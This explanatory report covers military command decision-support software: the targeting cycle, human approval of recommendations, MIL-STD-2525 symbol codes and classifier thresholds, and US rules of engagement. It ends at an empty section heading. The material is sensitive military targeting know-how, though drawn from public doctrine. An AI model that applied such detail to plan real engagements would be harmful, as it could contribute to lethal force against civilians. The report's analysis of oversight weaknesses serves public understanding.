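# Decision-support software in military command: map symbols, rules of engagement and human approval

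## What does decision-support software do in military command, and what does a human approve?

Command and control is the military term for the authority and direction a commander exercises over the forces assigned to a mission. Staff at a headquarters collect reports, work out what is happening, choose a response and send orders to units. Computers have helped with this for decades. Software joins successive reports of the same object from radars and other sensors into one record, called a track. Tracks drawn on a map give a picture of the area. US doctrine calls a single identical display of this kind, shared by more than one command, a common operational picture (many people say "common operating picture").

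A decision-support system is software that gives a commander analyses, predictions or recommendations but leaves the decision to a person. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) sorts these systems into three overlapping types: those that collect and present data, those that forecast, and those that propose a course of action. Older systems follow fixed rules, such as a formula for calculating an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, so the same input always gives the same output. Newer ones use machine learning, which finds statistical patterns in large amounts of data, and it is often hard to trace how they get from input to output.

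The newest systems also do much of the work before and after a recommendation. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) lists six functions: ingesting all kinds of data, generating information suited to each user, letting users build their own displays, automating the steps that carry out a decision, sharing the data with others, and exchanging it directly with other military systems. An air defender, for example, needs a report of airborne objects that might pose a threat and the friendly units that could intercept them. When the steps after a decision are automated, a person's approval takes effect with little further human action. In the US military's Maven Smart System, an approval triggers the transfer of target information and fire orders to artillery units.

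Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, wrote in March 2026 that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Even if they do, many smaller decisions come before a shot, and software now provides input for most of them.

### The targeting cycle

Armed forces organise decisions about targets in a repeating process called the targeting cycle. The US joint manual on targeting, *JP 3-60* (2018), divides it into six phases. Commanders first set objectives. Staff then develop and prioritise targets, and analysts match weapons or other means to each target and estimate the effects, including harm to civilians. The commander approves a list of targets and assigns forces to them, units plan and carry out their missions, and staff assess the results.

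Much of this is slow. Planned air attacks depend on an air tasking order, a directive that specifies the air missions for a 24-hour period. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that the standard process for producing an order and starting to execute it takes 72 hours. Doctrine calls this planned process deliberate targeting. Targets that appear too late for the plan go through dynamic targeting, for which air planners hold back only a small number of alert aircraft. Dynamic targeting has its own six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The US services' shared manual, ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), has restricted distribution, so the detailed procedures are not public, but *JP 3-60* describes the steps well enough to follow one object through them.

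### An unidentified aircraft nears a base

Suppose a radar at a defended air base detects an aircraft 120 kilometres away, flying straight towards the base at 720 kilometres an hour. The aircraft does not answer radio calls, and no flight plan seems to match it. It will be overhead in ten minutes. The command software recommends sending an interceptor, a fighter kept ready on the base, and an officer must approve or reject the recommendation.

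At the find step, the track is only an "emerging target", meaning a detection that merits evaluation. Staff may conclude that it is a potential target, that it is not a target, or that they don't yet know, in which case they keep looking.

At the fix step, operators turn more sensors on the object to establish where it is, what it is and how much time they have. Under *JP 3-60*, this step should yield positive identification, the degree of certainty about what a target is that the rules require before an attack. The base does not have it, because radar gives position and speed but doesn't show who is in the cockpit or why. The software therefore draws the track with a map symbol coded "unknown". Operators must then keep sensors on the object through the track step. If they lose it, they have to fix it again, and possibly find it again.

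There may be thirty other tracks on the screen, so the software ranks them. The ranking can mix two kinds of prediction that deserve very different levels of trust. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that also published *Beyond Targeting*, separates predictions based on physical laws from predictions about what people will do, which lack accurate models and directly observed data. The software can calculate that an aircraft will be overhead in ten minutes if it holds its course, but "probably hostile" is a guess about intent. If the software combines both into one threat score, the officer can't tell how much of the score is calculation.

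The next task, also part of the target step, is to pair the track with something to send. A surface-to-air missile might arrive sooner than a fighter, but it can only destroy the aircraft. A fighter pilot can fly alongside, look, signal and report back, so the recommendation to send the fighter leaves open whether to destroy the aircraft. Before anyone approves an attack, staff must also check it against the law of war, the rules of engagement (the orders that say when, where, against whom and on whose authority force may be used) and the list of protected places and objects. They must estimate civilian harm and make sure that no friendly aircraft is in the way. The manual says this work can take a long time and allows staff to start it during earlier steps.

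The officer at the base has little time to use. Say the fighter needs five minutes from order to take-off, flies at 900 kilometres an hour, and should meet the stranger at least 24 kilometres out. The stranger reaches that point after eight minutes. The fighter needs 6.6 minutes to get there, counting take-off. That leaves 1.4 minutes, or 84 seconds, in which to read the recommendation, check it and decide. (The figures are invented, but changing them moves the deadline without removing it.)

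If the officer approves, the fighter takes off. Firing requires a separate order in the engage step, and efforts to identify the aircraft continue before and after that order. If the pilot finds a business jet with a dead radio, for example, the identity on the track changes and the fighter escorts the jet away. If the fighter attacks, the assess step begins with a first estimate of whether the weapon hit and what effect it had. A confirmed miss may lead to a second attack.

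### What the officer's yes covers

"Dispatch approval" here means an officer's decision to send a recommended unit, aircraft, drone or weapon against a track. It is not a doctrinal term. Doctrine divides this decision into several acts, each of which settles only part of it.

| Act | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tasking order | Which units fly or stand ready, and for what missions, over a set period | What to do about an object that nobody planned for |
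| Sensor tasking | Which sensor looks at the object | Whether anyone may attack it |
| Commit | Which aircraft or missile unit prepares to engage | Whether it may fire |
| Clearance of fires | Whether a shot would endanger friendly forces or aircraft in the area | Whether the object is a lawful target |
| Engagement decision, by someone who holds engagement authority | Whether a unit may attack the target | Whether the facts still hold when the weapon is ready |

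Air defence separates these powers. The U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025), an advisory that applies existing doctrine but is not itself authoritative, lists identification, commit and engagement. The area air defence commander exercises all three for a whole theatre and may delegate them to regional or sector commanders. In the advisory's example, an air base commander has received authority to use the base's own weapons inside a base defence zone, a block of airspace that extends no further than the range of the short-range weapons defending the base.

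The officer in the example may well have the authority to commit the fighter but not to let it shoot. The officer could then properly launch it, but would have to call someone else for permission to fire. A screen with a single "approve" button obscures this difference. The officer may think the button only launches a fighter to have a look, when clicking it also approves everything that follows.

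Drones make the problem sharper because the same drone may be sent either to look at a track or to strike it. Sending it to look is sensor tasking, which happens in the find and fix steps before anyone has approved an attack, while sending it to strike requires the whole target step and an engagement decision. *JP 3-60* notes that an aircraft carrying both sensors and weapons can carry out every step from find to assess on its own, with a much shorter coordination and approval process. Once an armed drone has been sent to look, only the authority to strike is missing, so an approval has to state its purpose as well as name what is being sent.

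### Decision support and autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon system can identify, select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, find that these weapons work only in the part of the targeting cycle where forces carry out attacks, whereas decision support can be used in nearly all of it, from drawing up target lists to assessing damage. They also find that an autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant will attack unless something stops it, while the same mistake in a decision-support system harms nobody until a person believes it and acts on it.

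The distinction is sound in principle, but the same machine can fall into either category. The US Patriot air-defence missile system, with identical equipment, can run in a manual mode, in which the operator engages the target the system has selected, or an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that a system's configuration, its rules of engagement and the command over it can decide which category it falls into. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New JIATF 401 Handbook Reframes Counter-Drone Defense Around Five First Principles*, a US counter-drone handbook also ties autonomy to context, with wider latitude expected in contested combat zones than in defence of the homeland.

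People usually describe these settings by the human's place in a loop of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the system cannot use force until a person acts. With a human on the loop, the system can proceed by itself, but a person watches it and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene once the system is running.

Under management by consent, the system acts only after a person approves, while under management by exception, it acts unless a person refuses in time. If the officer at the base spends those 84 seconds on the telephone, the fighter stays on the ground under management by consent and takes off under management by exception.

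Consent is on the whole the safer of the two, but it guarantees less than it appears to, because a person can say yes to everything. Nadibaidze and colleagues warn that approvers may become "rubber stamps", especially when events move fast. If *e* is the share of the software's recommendations that are wrong, and *a* is the share of those wrong recommendations that the approver accepts, then the share of all recommendations that end in a wrong action is *e* × *a*. If *a* is 1, the approver stops none of the errors, and the results are the same as those of an autonomous weapon running the same software, only slower. The target is no better protected, although there is still a responsible person, which matters in law.

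A high acceptance rate doesn't prove rubber-stamping. If 20 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, a perfect approver accepts 980 and an approver who reads none accepts all 1,000. A commander looking at the totals might not notice the difference between 98 and 100 per cent, even though the second approver missed all 20 errors. The number of wrong recommendations each approver refused is a better measure, but somebody has to find out afterwards which ones were wrong.

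Even an approver who makes no mistakes can judge only what appears on the screen. In the policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that such software structures the decision before the human enters it. In their illustrative scenario, an analyst receives a ranked list of targets with confidence levels and estimates of civilian harm, picks one and asks for strike options. The target then prepares to move, and the software, now restricted to forces already in place, offers a weapon with a larger blast and a revised estimate of the harm. The officers weigh the risk that the target escapes against the added risk to civilians, but they rely on the software's estimates and choose among the options it generated. Because the scenario is imagined, it shows how the software could shape a decision, but not how strong that effect is in practice. An approver can refuse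 a bad recommendation but has no similar way to reject the omission of a better option, which at the base might be a telephone call to civilian air traffic control.

Automation bias and algorithm aversion can lead an approver into opposite errors. Automation bias means following a machine's advice, or relying on the absence of an alert, when the available evidence should have led the approver to do otherwise. The officer at the base would show it by launching the fighter despite a matching flight plan on the desk, or by ignoring a second aircraft in plain view because the software had raised no alert. Algorithm aversion means rejecting sound advice because it comes from a machine. The officer would show it by keeping the fighter on the ground despite a recommendation that the officer would have accepted from a colleague.

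## What do the symbols on a military map tell a machine and its operator?

The officer at the base first sees the unidentified aircraft as a small yellow shape on a map. Software draws that shape from a string of digits, and the programs that rank tracks and pair them with weapons can read the same string. MIL-STD-2525, the US military standard for map symbols, sets the rules for both the shape and the string. Edition D of the standard, the Department of Defense's *Joint Military Symbology* (2014), justifies using pictures on the grounds that people with very different training and experience take in a graphic faster than text alone.

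A map symbol records a judgement that a person or program has made about an object. The officer who approves a recommendation usually sees that judgement without the evidence for it, so it matters what a symbol can express and what information is lost before it reaches the screen.

### The parts of a symbol

The shape of a symbol's border, called the frame, indicates whose side the object is on and whether it is in space, in the air, on land, at sea or under water. On land, for example, a friendly unit has a rectangle, a neutral one a square, a hostile one a diamond and an unknown one a quatrefoil, a shape with four lobes. Frames are open at the bottom for aircraft and at the top for submarines. A solid line means that the object is at that position now, while a dashed line means that its presence there is planned, expected or suspected.

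The fill is the colour inside the frame: blue for friendly, red for hostile, green for neutral and yellow for unknown. The frame's shape already gives the same information, so crews can read the symbols on a single-colour screen and soldiers can draw them in pencil.

The icon in the middle of the frame shows the kind of object, such as a fighter or an infantry unit. Smaller signs inside the frame, called modifiers, add detail. One shows what refuelling gear a tanker aircraft has, and another means "hijacking".

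Amplifiers are optional text or graphics outside the frame. They can give an object's speed, altitude and track number, or the codes that its identification transponder sends back. A busy map soon fills with such text, and the standard advises designers to show only essential amplifiers.

### Standard identities

The most important part of the symbol for an approval is the standard identity, the label for whose side the object is on. Edition D lists six identities, plus "pending", which it classes as a valid condition but not as an identity. The definitions come from a NATO agreement, STANAG 1241.

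| Code digit | Label | Meaning | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Pending | Nobody has yet put the track through identification | Yellow |
| 1 | Unknown | Someone has evaluated the track but not identified it | Yellow |
| 2 | Assumed friend | Its characteristics, behaviour or origin lead people to assume that it is a friend | Blue |
| 3 | Friend | It belongs to a declared, presumed or recognised friendly nation, faction or group | Blue |
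| 4 | Neutral | Its characteristics, behaviour, origin or nationality indicate that it neither supports nor opposes friendly forces | Green |
| 5 | Suspect | It is potentially hostile because of its characteristics, behaviour, origin or nationality | Red |
| 6 | Hostile | Its characteristics, behaviour or origin indicate a threat to friendly forces | Red |

Pending and unknown tracks share a colour but call for different actions. Nobody has yet tried to identify a pending track, so the next step is to try. Someone has already tried and failed to identify an unknown track, such as the aircraft approaching the base, and another look with the same sensor may not help.

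The line between suspect and hostile is vague. The standard lists nearly the same kinds of evidence for both labels (nationality is listed only for suspect), and the difference is whether that evidence points to a possible threat or an actual one. It gives no test, score or minimum amount of evidence for moving a track from one label to the other. Two headquarters could follow the standard fully and still label the same aircraft differently, unless their commanders have agreed on their own criteria.

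Edition D also defines a few code words for suspicious tracks that behave like ordinary traffic. A "zombie" is a suspect aircraft that obeys air traffic control rules or follows a recognised traffic pattern. A "traveler" is a suspect ship on a recognised route. An officer would surely want to know this before sending a fighter, but neither word has its own value in the code for standard identity, so a program that reads only that code can't distinguish these tracks from other suspects.

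Even the label "hostile" is defined as one that "does not necessarily imply clearance to engage", meaning permission to shoot. The rules of engagement determine who may give that clearance.

### Editions and NATO's version

Many of the shapes on a military map come from a system that the US Army Corps of Engineers devised in 1917. NATO published its first symbol standard, APP-6, in the 1980s, and the US Department of Defense issued MIL-STD-2525 in 1994. NATO then based APP-6A on edition A of the US standard, and edition D of the US standard in turn follows the text of NATO's APP-6(C) more closely than earlier editions did.

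Edition D also lets software assemble symbols from components, whereas earlier editions listed every possible symbol in advance. The Department of Defense amended edition D in August 2018 with "Change 1" (*Joint Military Symbology*, 2018).

The current edition, E, is the Department of Defense's *Joint Military Symbology*, dated 31 December 2022. Its statement of scope matches edition D's word for word, so its purpose is the same. The department has since amended this edition too, and the amendment, "Change 1", is supported by Mission Command's *mil-sym-java*, an open-source drawing library that US Army command software has used for years.

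Old editions of the symbol standards remain available after new ones come out. The *Military symbology styles* in ArcGIS, a commercial mapping package, cover eight US and NATO editions, going back to edition B. Allied headquarters may therefore exchange symbols between systems that use different editions.

### Reading the twenty digits

A command system draws each symbol from a string of digits called the symbol identification code, or SIDC. In edition D the code has 20 digits, plus another ten if a country or organisation adds its own extension. The standard makes the codes optional but highly recommends them, partly because they use little bandwidth.

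Take a hostile fighter, 10060100001101040000, and a neutral civilian aeroplane, 10040100001201000000. The digits break down as follows.

| Digits | Field | Hostile fighter | Neutral civilian aeroplane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Version | 10 (original edition D) | 10 (original edition D) |
| 3 | Context | 0 (reality) | 0 (reality) |
| 4 | Standard identity | 6 (hostile) | 4 (neutral) |
| 5–6 | Symbol set | 01 (air) | 01 (air) |
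| 7 | Status | 0 (present) | 0 (present) |
| 8 | Headquarters, task force or dummy | 0 (unknown) | 0 (unknown) |
| 9–10 | Size of unit, or type of mobility | 00 (unknown) | 00 (unknown) |
| 11–12 | Entity | 11 (military) | 12 (civilian) |
| 13–14 | Entity type | 01 (fixed wing) | 01 (fixed wing) |
| 15–16 | Entity subtype | 04 (fighter) | 00 (none) |
| 17–18 | First modifier | 00 (none) | 00 (none) |
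| 19–20 | Second modifier | 00 (none) | 00 (none) |

A program can reclassify a suspect fighter as hostile by changing only the fourth digit of its symbol code, from 10050100001101040000 to 10060100001101040000. The rest of the code, including the aircraft's type and status, stays the same. The code has no check digit like the one that catches typing errors in credit card numbers, and 5 and 6 are both valid, so no one can tell from the code alone that the change was a mistake.

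Changing the third digit from 0 to 1 turns the hostile fighter's code into 10160100001101040000, the code for a "faker", a friendly aircraft that plays the enemy in an exercise. It is also red on the screen, and only an exercise marking on the frame distinguishes it from a real enemy. A program that checked the fourth digit but ignored the third would treat a friendly pilot as hostile.

The version digits determine which rules apply to the rest of the code. Edition D assigned 10 to its original symbols and reserved 11 to 39 for later changes. In the library from Mission Command, 10 stands for NATO's APP-6D, 11 for edition D with Change 1, and 15 for edition E with Change 1. Both example codes start with 10, so the library would draw them with NATO's symbols. The code for a hostile fighter under edition E with Change 1 would start with 15, but replacing only the first two digits is not a safe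 way to convert a code. Under edition D's rules, a new version number means that some established icon, modifier or drawing rule has changed, so a converter also has to check the remaining digits against the new tables.

### The engagement bar

A map can also show what friendly forces are doing about an object. In the foreword to edition C, from 2008, the Department of Defense described the exchange of information between command systems as "expanding into the weapons control or engagement domain". Edition D has an optional amplifier for marking engagements, called the engagement bar. One bar sits directly above the symbol for the hostile track, and another above the symbol for the friendly unit assigned to deal with it.

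The text in the bar follows the pattern A:BBB-CC. The first part is empty if the operator's own ship controls the engagement and R if someone else does. The middle part gives the stage: ASN for assign or cover, ENG for engage, MIF for missile in flight, HF for hold fire, and CF for cease fire. The last part names the weapon or asset, such as M for a missile, GN for a gun, or UV for an unmanned vehicle. For example, "R:ASN-UV" above a track means that a unit outside the operator's control has assigned an unmanned vehicle to it.

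Two further stage codes, MBE (management by exception) and M<T ("MBE less than threshold"), concern the human role directly. The standard lists both without explaining them. If MBE has its usual meaning, the system will go ahead unless the officer refuses, so the code may be the most urgent text on the screen. M<T presumably warns that the time left to refuse has fallen below some limit, but a designer would have to decide on its meaning and an operator would have to learn it.

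The list has no code for a recommendation awaiting approval. A designer who used ASN for that purpose would make the software's proposal look the same as a commander's order. Similarly, the drone code "UV" covers both a drone sent to look at a track and one sent to strike it.

The bar's colour follows one of two schemes. When the bar describes an engagement, it takes the colour of the symbol beneath it, red for the hostile track and blue for the friendly unit. When staff use it to designate targets, a hostile target gets a red bar, a hostile non-target a white one, and a hostile track that has expired an orange one. A white bar above a red symbol means that someone considers the object hostile but has decided it is not a target. An obvious example would be an enemy medical aircraft, which the law of war generally protects.

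The white bar is useful because it distinguishes "hostile" from "target" on the screen, as the definition of hostile does in words. A red bar above a hostile track is less clear. It can mean that the track is part of an engagement or that someone has designated it as a target, so an operator has to know which scheme the display uses. The reds are also nearly the same. One of the standard's sample reds for hostile symbols has an RGB value of 255, 48, 49, and the red for targets is 255, 0, 0.

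### What a display can leave out

Seven labels share four colours. Suspect and hostile are both red and differ only in the frame line, which is solid for hostile and made of alternating black and white dots for suspect. The difference is slight on a small symbol, and some displays remove it. The Department of Defense allows designers to reduce a symbol to a coloured dot, which makes suspect and hostile aircraft look identical. Land equipment and civilian ships may also appear without frames, so a red tank icon could be suspect or hostile.

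These choices are legitimate, because a screen with hundreds of full symbols is hard to read. The standard suggests that an operator might show friendly forces as dots and potential threats in full detail. But it leaves such settings to the designer and the user, and a display that draws every track as a dot still complies.

Designers may fill civilian symbols with purple, which makes an airliner easy to pick out, but suspect and hostile tracks must stay red. If an airliner shown in purple as neutral strays from its route and someone relabels it as suspect, its fill turns red just when an officer most needs a reminder that civilians may be on board. Digits 11 and 12 of its symbol code still mark it as civilian, and so does the icon if the display shows icons. If the display shows only frames and fills, nothing on the map distinguishes the airliner from a suspect bomber.

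A symbol's position can also mislead. For suspect tracks, the display doesn't show status, so the operator can't tell whether the object is at the marked position or is only believed to be there. Software may also use dead reckoning, estimating an object's current position from its last reported course and speed, and then mark the object as "present" there. At 720 kilometres an hour, the aircraft approaching the base covers six kilometres in 30 seconds. If the last radar report is that old, the symbol is six kilometres from where a sensor last detected the aircraft, and if the pilot has turned since then, the symbol is in the wrong place. A dotted line back to the last reported position would show this gap, but the line is an optional amplifier.

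The standard has a two-character field, or amplifier, for rating a source and its information, separate from the symbol's 20-digit code. A letter gives the reliability of the source, from A ("completely reliable") to E ("unreliable"), with F for a source that nobody can judge. A number gives the credibility of the information, from 1 ("confirmed by other sources") to 5 ("improbable"), with 6 for information whose truth nobody can judge. A track rated A1 and a track rated E5 can therefore have the same code, and they look the same unless the display shows the amplifier.

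The standard provides an ellipse, a box and a line of bearing to show the area where an object probably is, given the accuracy of the sensor. It has no similar graphic for doubt about identity, and no amplifier field records whether a person or a program chose the label. Symbols that an operator has created by hand carry the letters "MAN", but there is no equivalent mark for a label from a classifier.

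### What happens to a 70 per cent score

A classifier is a program that sorts objects into categories, and it usually produces a probability. Suppose one gives a 70 per cent probability that one aircraft is hostile and a 99 per cent probability that another is. To draw the symbols, the command software must convert each probability into a single digit. MIL-STD-2525 has no rule for this, so a designer has to pick a threshold.

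With a threshold of 60 per cent for "hostile", an aircraft scored at 70 per cent and one scored at 99 per cent both get a 6 in the symbol code. If both are fighters, they have the same full code, 10060100001101040000, and the same red symbol. If the classifier's probabilities are accurate, 30 of every 100 aircraft scored at 70 per cent are not hostile, compared with one of every 100 scored at 99 per cent. An operator shown 100 fighters from each group sees 200 identical symbols, of which 31 are wrong. An operator who knew only the overall error rate of 15.5 per cent would trust the first group far too much and the second too little.

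A designer could instead label scores from 60 to 90 per cent as suspect and higher ones as hostile. The 70 per cent aircraft then gets a 5, which is an improvement, although suspect and hostile symbols are both red. The new boundary also causes distortion, because it separates the nearly equal scores of 89 and 91 per cent but gives the same label to scores of 91 and 99 per cent, whose error rates are nine and one per cent.

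The lost number matters most when new evidence arrives. Suppose the officer finds a flight plan that roughly matches, and that such a match is 20 times as likely for a harmless aircraft as for a hostile one. By Bayes' rule, the officer should divide the odds that the aircraft is hostile by 20:

- At 70 per cent, the odds are 0.70 / 0.30 = 2.33. After division they are 0.117, which is a probability of about 10 per cent.
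- At 99 per cent, the odds are 0.99 / 0.01 = 99. After division they are 4.95, which is a probability of about 83 per cent.

The same flight plan nearly clears one aircraft and leaves the other probably hostile. An officer who sees only two red symbols can't tell which case applies. (The calculation assumes that the classifier had not already taken the flight plan into account. If it had, the officer would be counting the same evidence twice.)

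The loss can also spread from one program to the next. If a ranking program receives only the 20 digits, it has to treat both aircraft as equally hostile, and any threat score it calculates will look more certain than the evidence allows. The symbol code doesn't include the original probability, although other messages between systems may carry it.

The standard allows a designer to display the classifier's score. One amplifier field holds up to 20 characters of additional information that the designer can choose, and "P HOSTILE 0.70" takes 14. Whether displaying the score would help depends on the classifier. If its 99 per cent scores were right only 80 per cent of the time, the precise figure could mislead an officer more than a plain label would. How people respond to displayed reliability has to be tested in experiments.

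### How far the standard limits a recommendation

The Department of Defense's rules for map symbols hardly limit what software can recommend. The department wrote that they are "not intended to constrain the manner in which the symbology is used". To comply, a system must draw the right frame for each identity, use colours with their set meanings, and produce codes that another compliant system will turn into the correct symbol. The symbol must match the code, but the rules don't test whether the code matches the aircraft. Software that recommended attacking every neutral track could still comply if it displayed those tracks correctly, using green for neutral.

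The standard does give other people a vocabulary for writing limits. The rule "Never recommend a weapon against a neutral track" becomes a check that the fourth digit is not 4, and every compliant system reads that digit the same way. This is very useful to a commander who has to combine software from several suppliers.

But this check is only as reliable as the process that set the digit. If a classifier mistakes an airliner for an enemy bomber and writes a 6, a rule that permits recommendations only against hostile tracks will permit one against the airliner. The check is more useful when the label comes from a separate source, such as an identification officer with access to civilian flight data, because the classifier and that source would then both have to be wrong.

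### Programs that read and draw the symbols

Software can draw a symbol from its code without machine learning. The ArcGIS styles are databases of symbol parts with instructions for assembling them, and a Ukrainian project, *Intelligent information system for automatic generation of symbols in the APP-6D standard*, automates the same job for NATO's symbols. Looking up a code's meaning is equally simple, as the table of digits above shows, so a program that has the code doesn't need to analyze the picture.

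Sometimes a symbol exists only as a picture, for example on a paper map, in a sketch, or in a screenshot from a partner's system. *Sketch Input Method Editor* (2023) deals with sketches. It uses 374 symbol categories selected from NATO's APP-6(B), which 67 people drew on phones and tablets, with or without a touch pen. Some categories differ by a single short line, so a program that misses a stroke could mistake one kind of unit for another. Personal drawing styles also vary a great deal, so the program has to detect tiny strokes in one place and disregard much larger differences elsewhere.

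There is little published research on how well current AI models read military symbols. The closest recent parallel is *ENC-QA* (2026), a set of questions about electronic navigational charts for vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. Like military maps, these charts use standardised symbols in which small differences matter. *ENC-QA* tests symbols both alone on a blank background and marked on a full chart among labels and overlapping features. This distinguishes models that cannot recognise a symbol at all from those that recognise it alone but not on a crowded chart. A military version would need to test symbols in both ways and include pairs that differ only in the frame, such as suspect and hostile.

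In *Towards AI-Assisted Generation of Military Training Scenarios*, Hans, Ustun and colleagues (2025) used language models to draft parts of military orders for training exercises. One model coordinates the work and questions helper models, each of which has access to one kind of information, such as the list of units or the terrain. The team first described the map in words, but the models often misread the layout, confused directions or failed to connect terrain with movement. Full map images didn't work well either, because they contained too much detail for the models. The team therefore added a helper that draws a simplified map for each question, showing only the relevant units, obstacles and lines.

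The experiments used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so they are weak evidence about what models can do in late 2026. The team's division of labour between people and software is likely to stay relevant for longer. Hans and colleagues let the software write the paragraph on movement and manoeuvre by itself, but they want an expert to verify where it places units over time. They chose unit positions for this check partly because they are easy to verify on a map. An expert would also need to watch for units missing from the simplified drawings, since the coordinating model can't take account of a unit that the helper has left out.

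## What do rules of engagement allow, and who may decide?

Two officers looking at the same hostile track may have different permissions to shoot because different commanders wrote their rules of engagement. An officer's permission can also change overnight while the track and its symbol stay the same.

### Law, policy and the mission

The Just Security legal essay *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth’s War with the Rules of Engagement* traces the rules to the law of armed conflict, national policy and the mission. The law sets minimum restrictions that always apply, and governments and commanders may also forbid attacks that the law would allow. A government may do so for political reasons, for example by banning strikes near the border of a country it wants to keep out of the war. A commander may do so for military reasons, for example to spare a bridge that friendly troops will need next week.

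Rules of engagement can't widen what the law allows, because an order doesn't make an unlawful attack lawful. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary’s Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026), the rules "must always be in accordance with the laws of war".

Commanders at each level may tighten the rules they receive, but they need authority from above to loosen them. Just Security cites Mark Martins, a retired brigadier general and military lawyer, who wrote that as many as nine subordinate levels add detail to the basic US rules. At the lowest level, soldiers get the rules on a pocket card, and aircrews find them in the air commander's special instructions.

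Operations officers lead the drafting of rules of engagement, and lawyers help them. The *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), a US military lawyers' reference, says lawyers should learn how the mission and the weapons work, so that they and the operators "speak the same language".

### The public part of the US rules

The basic document for US forces is the Standing Rules of Engagement, CJCSI 3121.01B, which the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued in June 2005. Just Security describes that edition as the most recent. The Department of Defense (2023) released a copy under the Freedom of Information Act with large parts removed.

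The public text contains the main definitions, the general policy on self-defence and the process for drafting rules. The removed parts cover who may declare a force hostile, which actions by an aircraft indicate hostile intent, and nearly all the ready-made rules that commanders can add. One page has the words "Aircrews may engage an airborne object:" with the conditions removed. There is good reason to keep them secret, since an enemy pilot who knew them could stay just short of them. But without the removed parts, outsiders usually can't check what an officer was allowed to order on a given day, or confirm a report that the rules have changed.

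Some sample messages remain in the release. In one, US allies "Purple" and "Yellow" are fighting over a border, and US forces must stay at least 50 nautical miles from both coasts. Once the fighting has stopped, a later message drops that limit and orders US forces to discourage a third country from restarting it by "all means short of armed force". An officer who missed the later message would still be following the old limit.

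Two non-binding handbooks show how other countries might draft such rules. Cole, a Royal Navy commander, and fellow officers drew on workshops and multinational exercises to prepare the *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (2009) as a common reference for any nation. The *Newport Rules of Engagement Handbook* has a similar purpose and also covers war games.

Allies in the same headquarters can work under different rules of engagement. US forces under a multinational commander follow that commander's rules for the mission if the defense secretary authorises it, but they keep the US rules on self-defence. If US forces and the allies fighting alongside them can't agree on common rules, the US forces follow their own and tell the allies beforehand.

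### Conduct and status

Under the US standing rules, forces may attack a target because of what it is doing or because of the force it belongs to.

Conduct here means hostile acts and hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or other people and property that the government has designated. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force against any of them. Both terms also cover force meant to stop US forces from carrying out their mission. Unit commanders always have the right and obligation to defend their units against either, but they may limit how individual members defend themselves.

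People at any level may decide whether an attack is imminent, using all the facts they know at the time. Under the rules, "imminent does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous", so an aircraft ten minutes from a base could qualify. The Department of Defense also writes that no list of actions will define hostile intent in every case. This flexibility protects crews by letting them act before the first missile is fired, but a nervous crew and a calm one could reach opposite conclusions from the same radar track, and both could defend their decision.

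The rules limit self-defence. When time permits, forces should warn the other side and give it a chance to withdraw. They may use force only while the threat continues, and no more than the response requires. Before firing at an aircraft, they should consider, among other things, whether it might be civilian, lost, in distress, hijacked or carrying a defector.

Once the appropriate authority has declared a force hostile, US forces may attack its members based on their status, without first seeing a hostile act or hostile intent. For example, they may attack an enemy bomber on its way home. The law of war still protects enemies who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight.

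For the officer at the base, self-defence depends on whether the aircraft is about to attack, while status depends on whether it belongs to the enemy's air force. Neither radar alone nor a hostile symbol can establish either. The symbol records an assessment of one object, so a track may have a 6 in its symbol code even when there has been no declaration, which is an official decision about a whole force.

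### Positive identification and weapons control status

Attacks based on status depend on positive identification. The card that US ground troops carried into Iraq in 2003 defined this as "a reasonable certainty" that the proposed target was a legitimate military target. The definition gives no percentage, so an officer can't use it to determine whether a classifier's score of 90 per cent is enough. The target must also be legitimate as well as correctly identified, so an officer who is certain that a vehicle is an ambulance may not attack it.

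Self-defence doesn't require the same knowledge of identity. A crew under missile attack may shoot back at the launcher without knowing whose it is.

Air defence commanders use a setting called weapons control status to tell units how much identification they need before they fire:

- **Weapons free:** units may fire at any aircraft that they have not positively identified as friendly.
- **Weapons tight:** units may fire only at aircraft that they have positively identified as hostile.
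- **Weapons hold:** units may fire only in self-defence or on a formal order.

The setting matters most for unknown tracks. Suppose a screen shows 40 aircraft, which operators have labelled, on good grounds, as 30 friendly, four hostile and six unknown. Crews may fire at the four hostile aircraft under weapons tight, and also at the six unknown ones under weapons free. Commanders therefore reserve weapons free for airspace where they expect no friendly or civilian traffic. The right of self-defence and the law of war apply under all three settings.

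"Weapons hold", a general setting for a unit or an area, is easy to confuse with "hold fire", an emergency order to stop shooting at a particular track. Hold fire is one of the codes in the engagement bar.

### Protected places and expected harm

A no-strike list names places that forces may not attack, such as hospitals, schools and places of worship. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSI 3160.01B* (2015), US staff nominate an entry, verify it, have it approved and distribute the list. They follow a separate procedure to change an entry's status, for example when an enemy starts firing from a protected building. A hospital below the point where an aircraft is intercepted might be on the list, though the aircraft itself won't be.

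The same instruction covers collateral damage estimation, the method for predicting harm to civilians and civilian property near a target. Commanders can set a threshold for this estimate. A local commander may approve the attack if the estimate is below the threshold; otherwise the decision goes to someone more senior. The thresholds for current operations are generally secret.

A change of weapon or location can therefore change who decides. If the fighter shoots the aircraft down over empty desert, the estimate may be zero and the decision may stay local. Over a town, falling wreckage could raise the estimate above the threshold. A staff in a hurry has a reason to prefer an option that needs no call to a higher headquarters, and to examine that option's estimate less critically.

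### Authority that higher commanders keep

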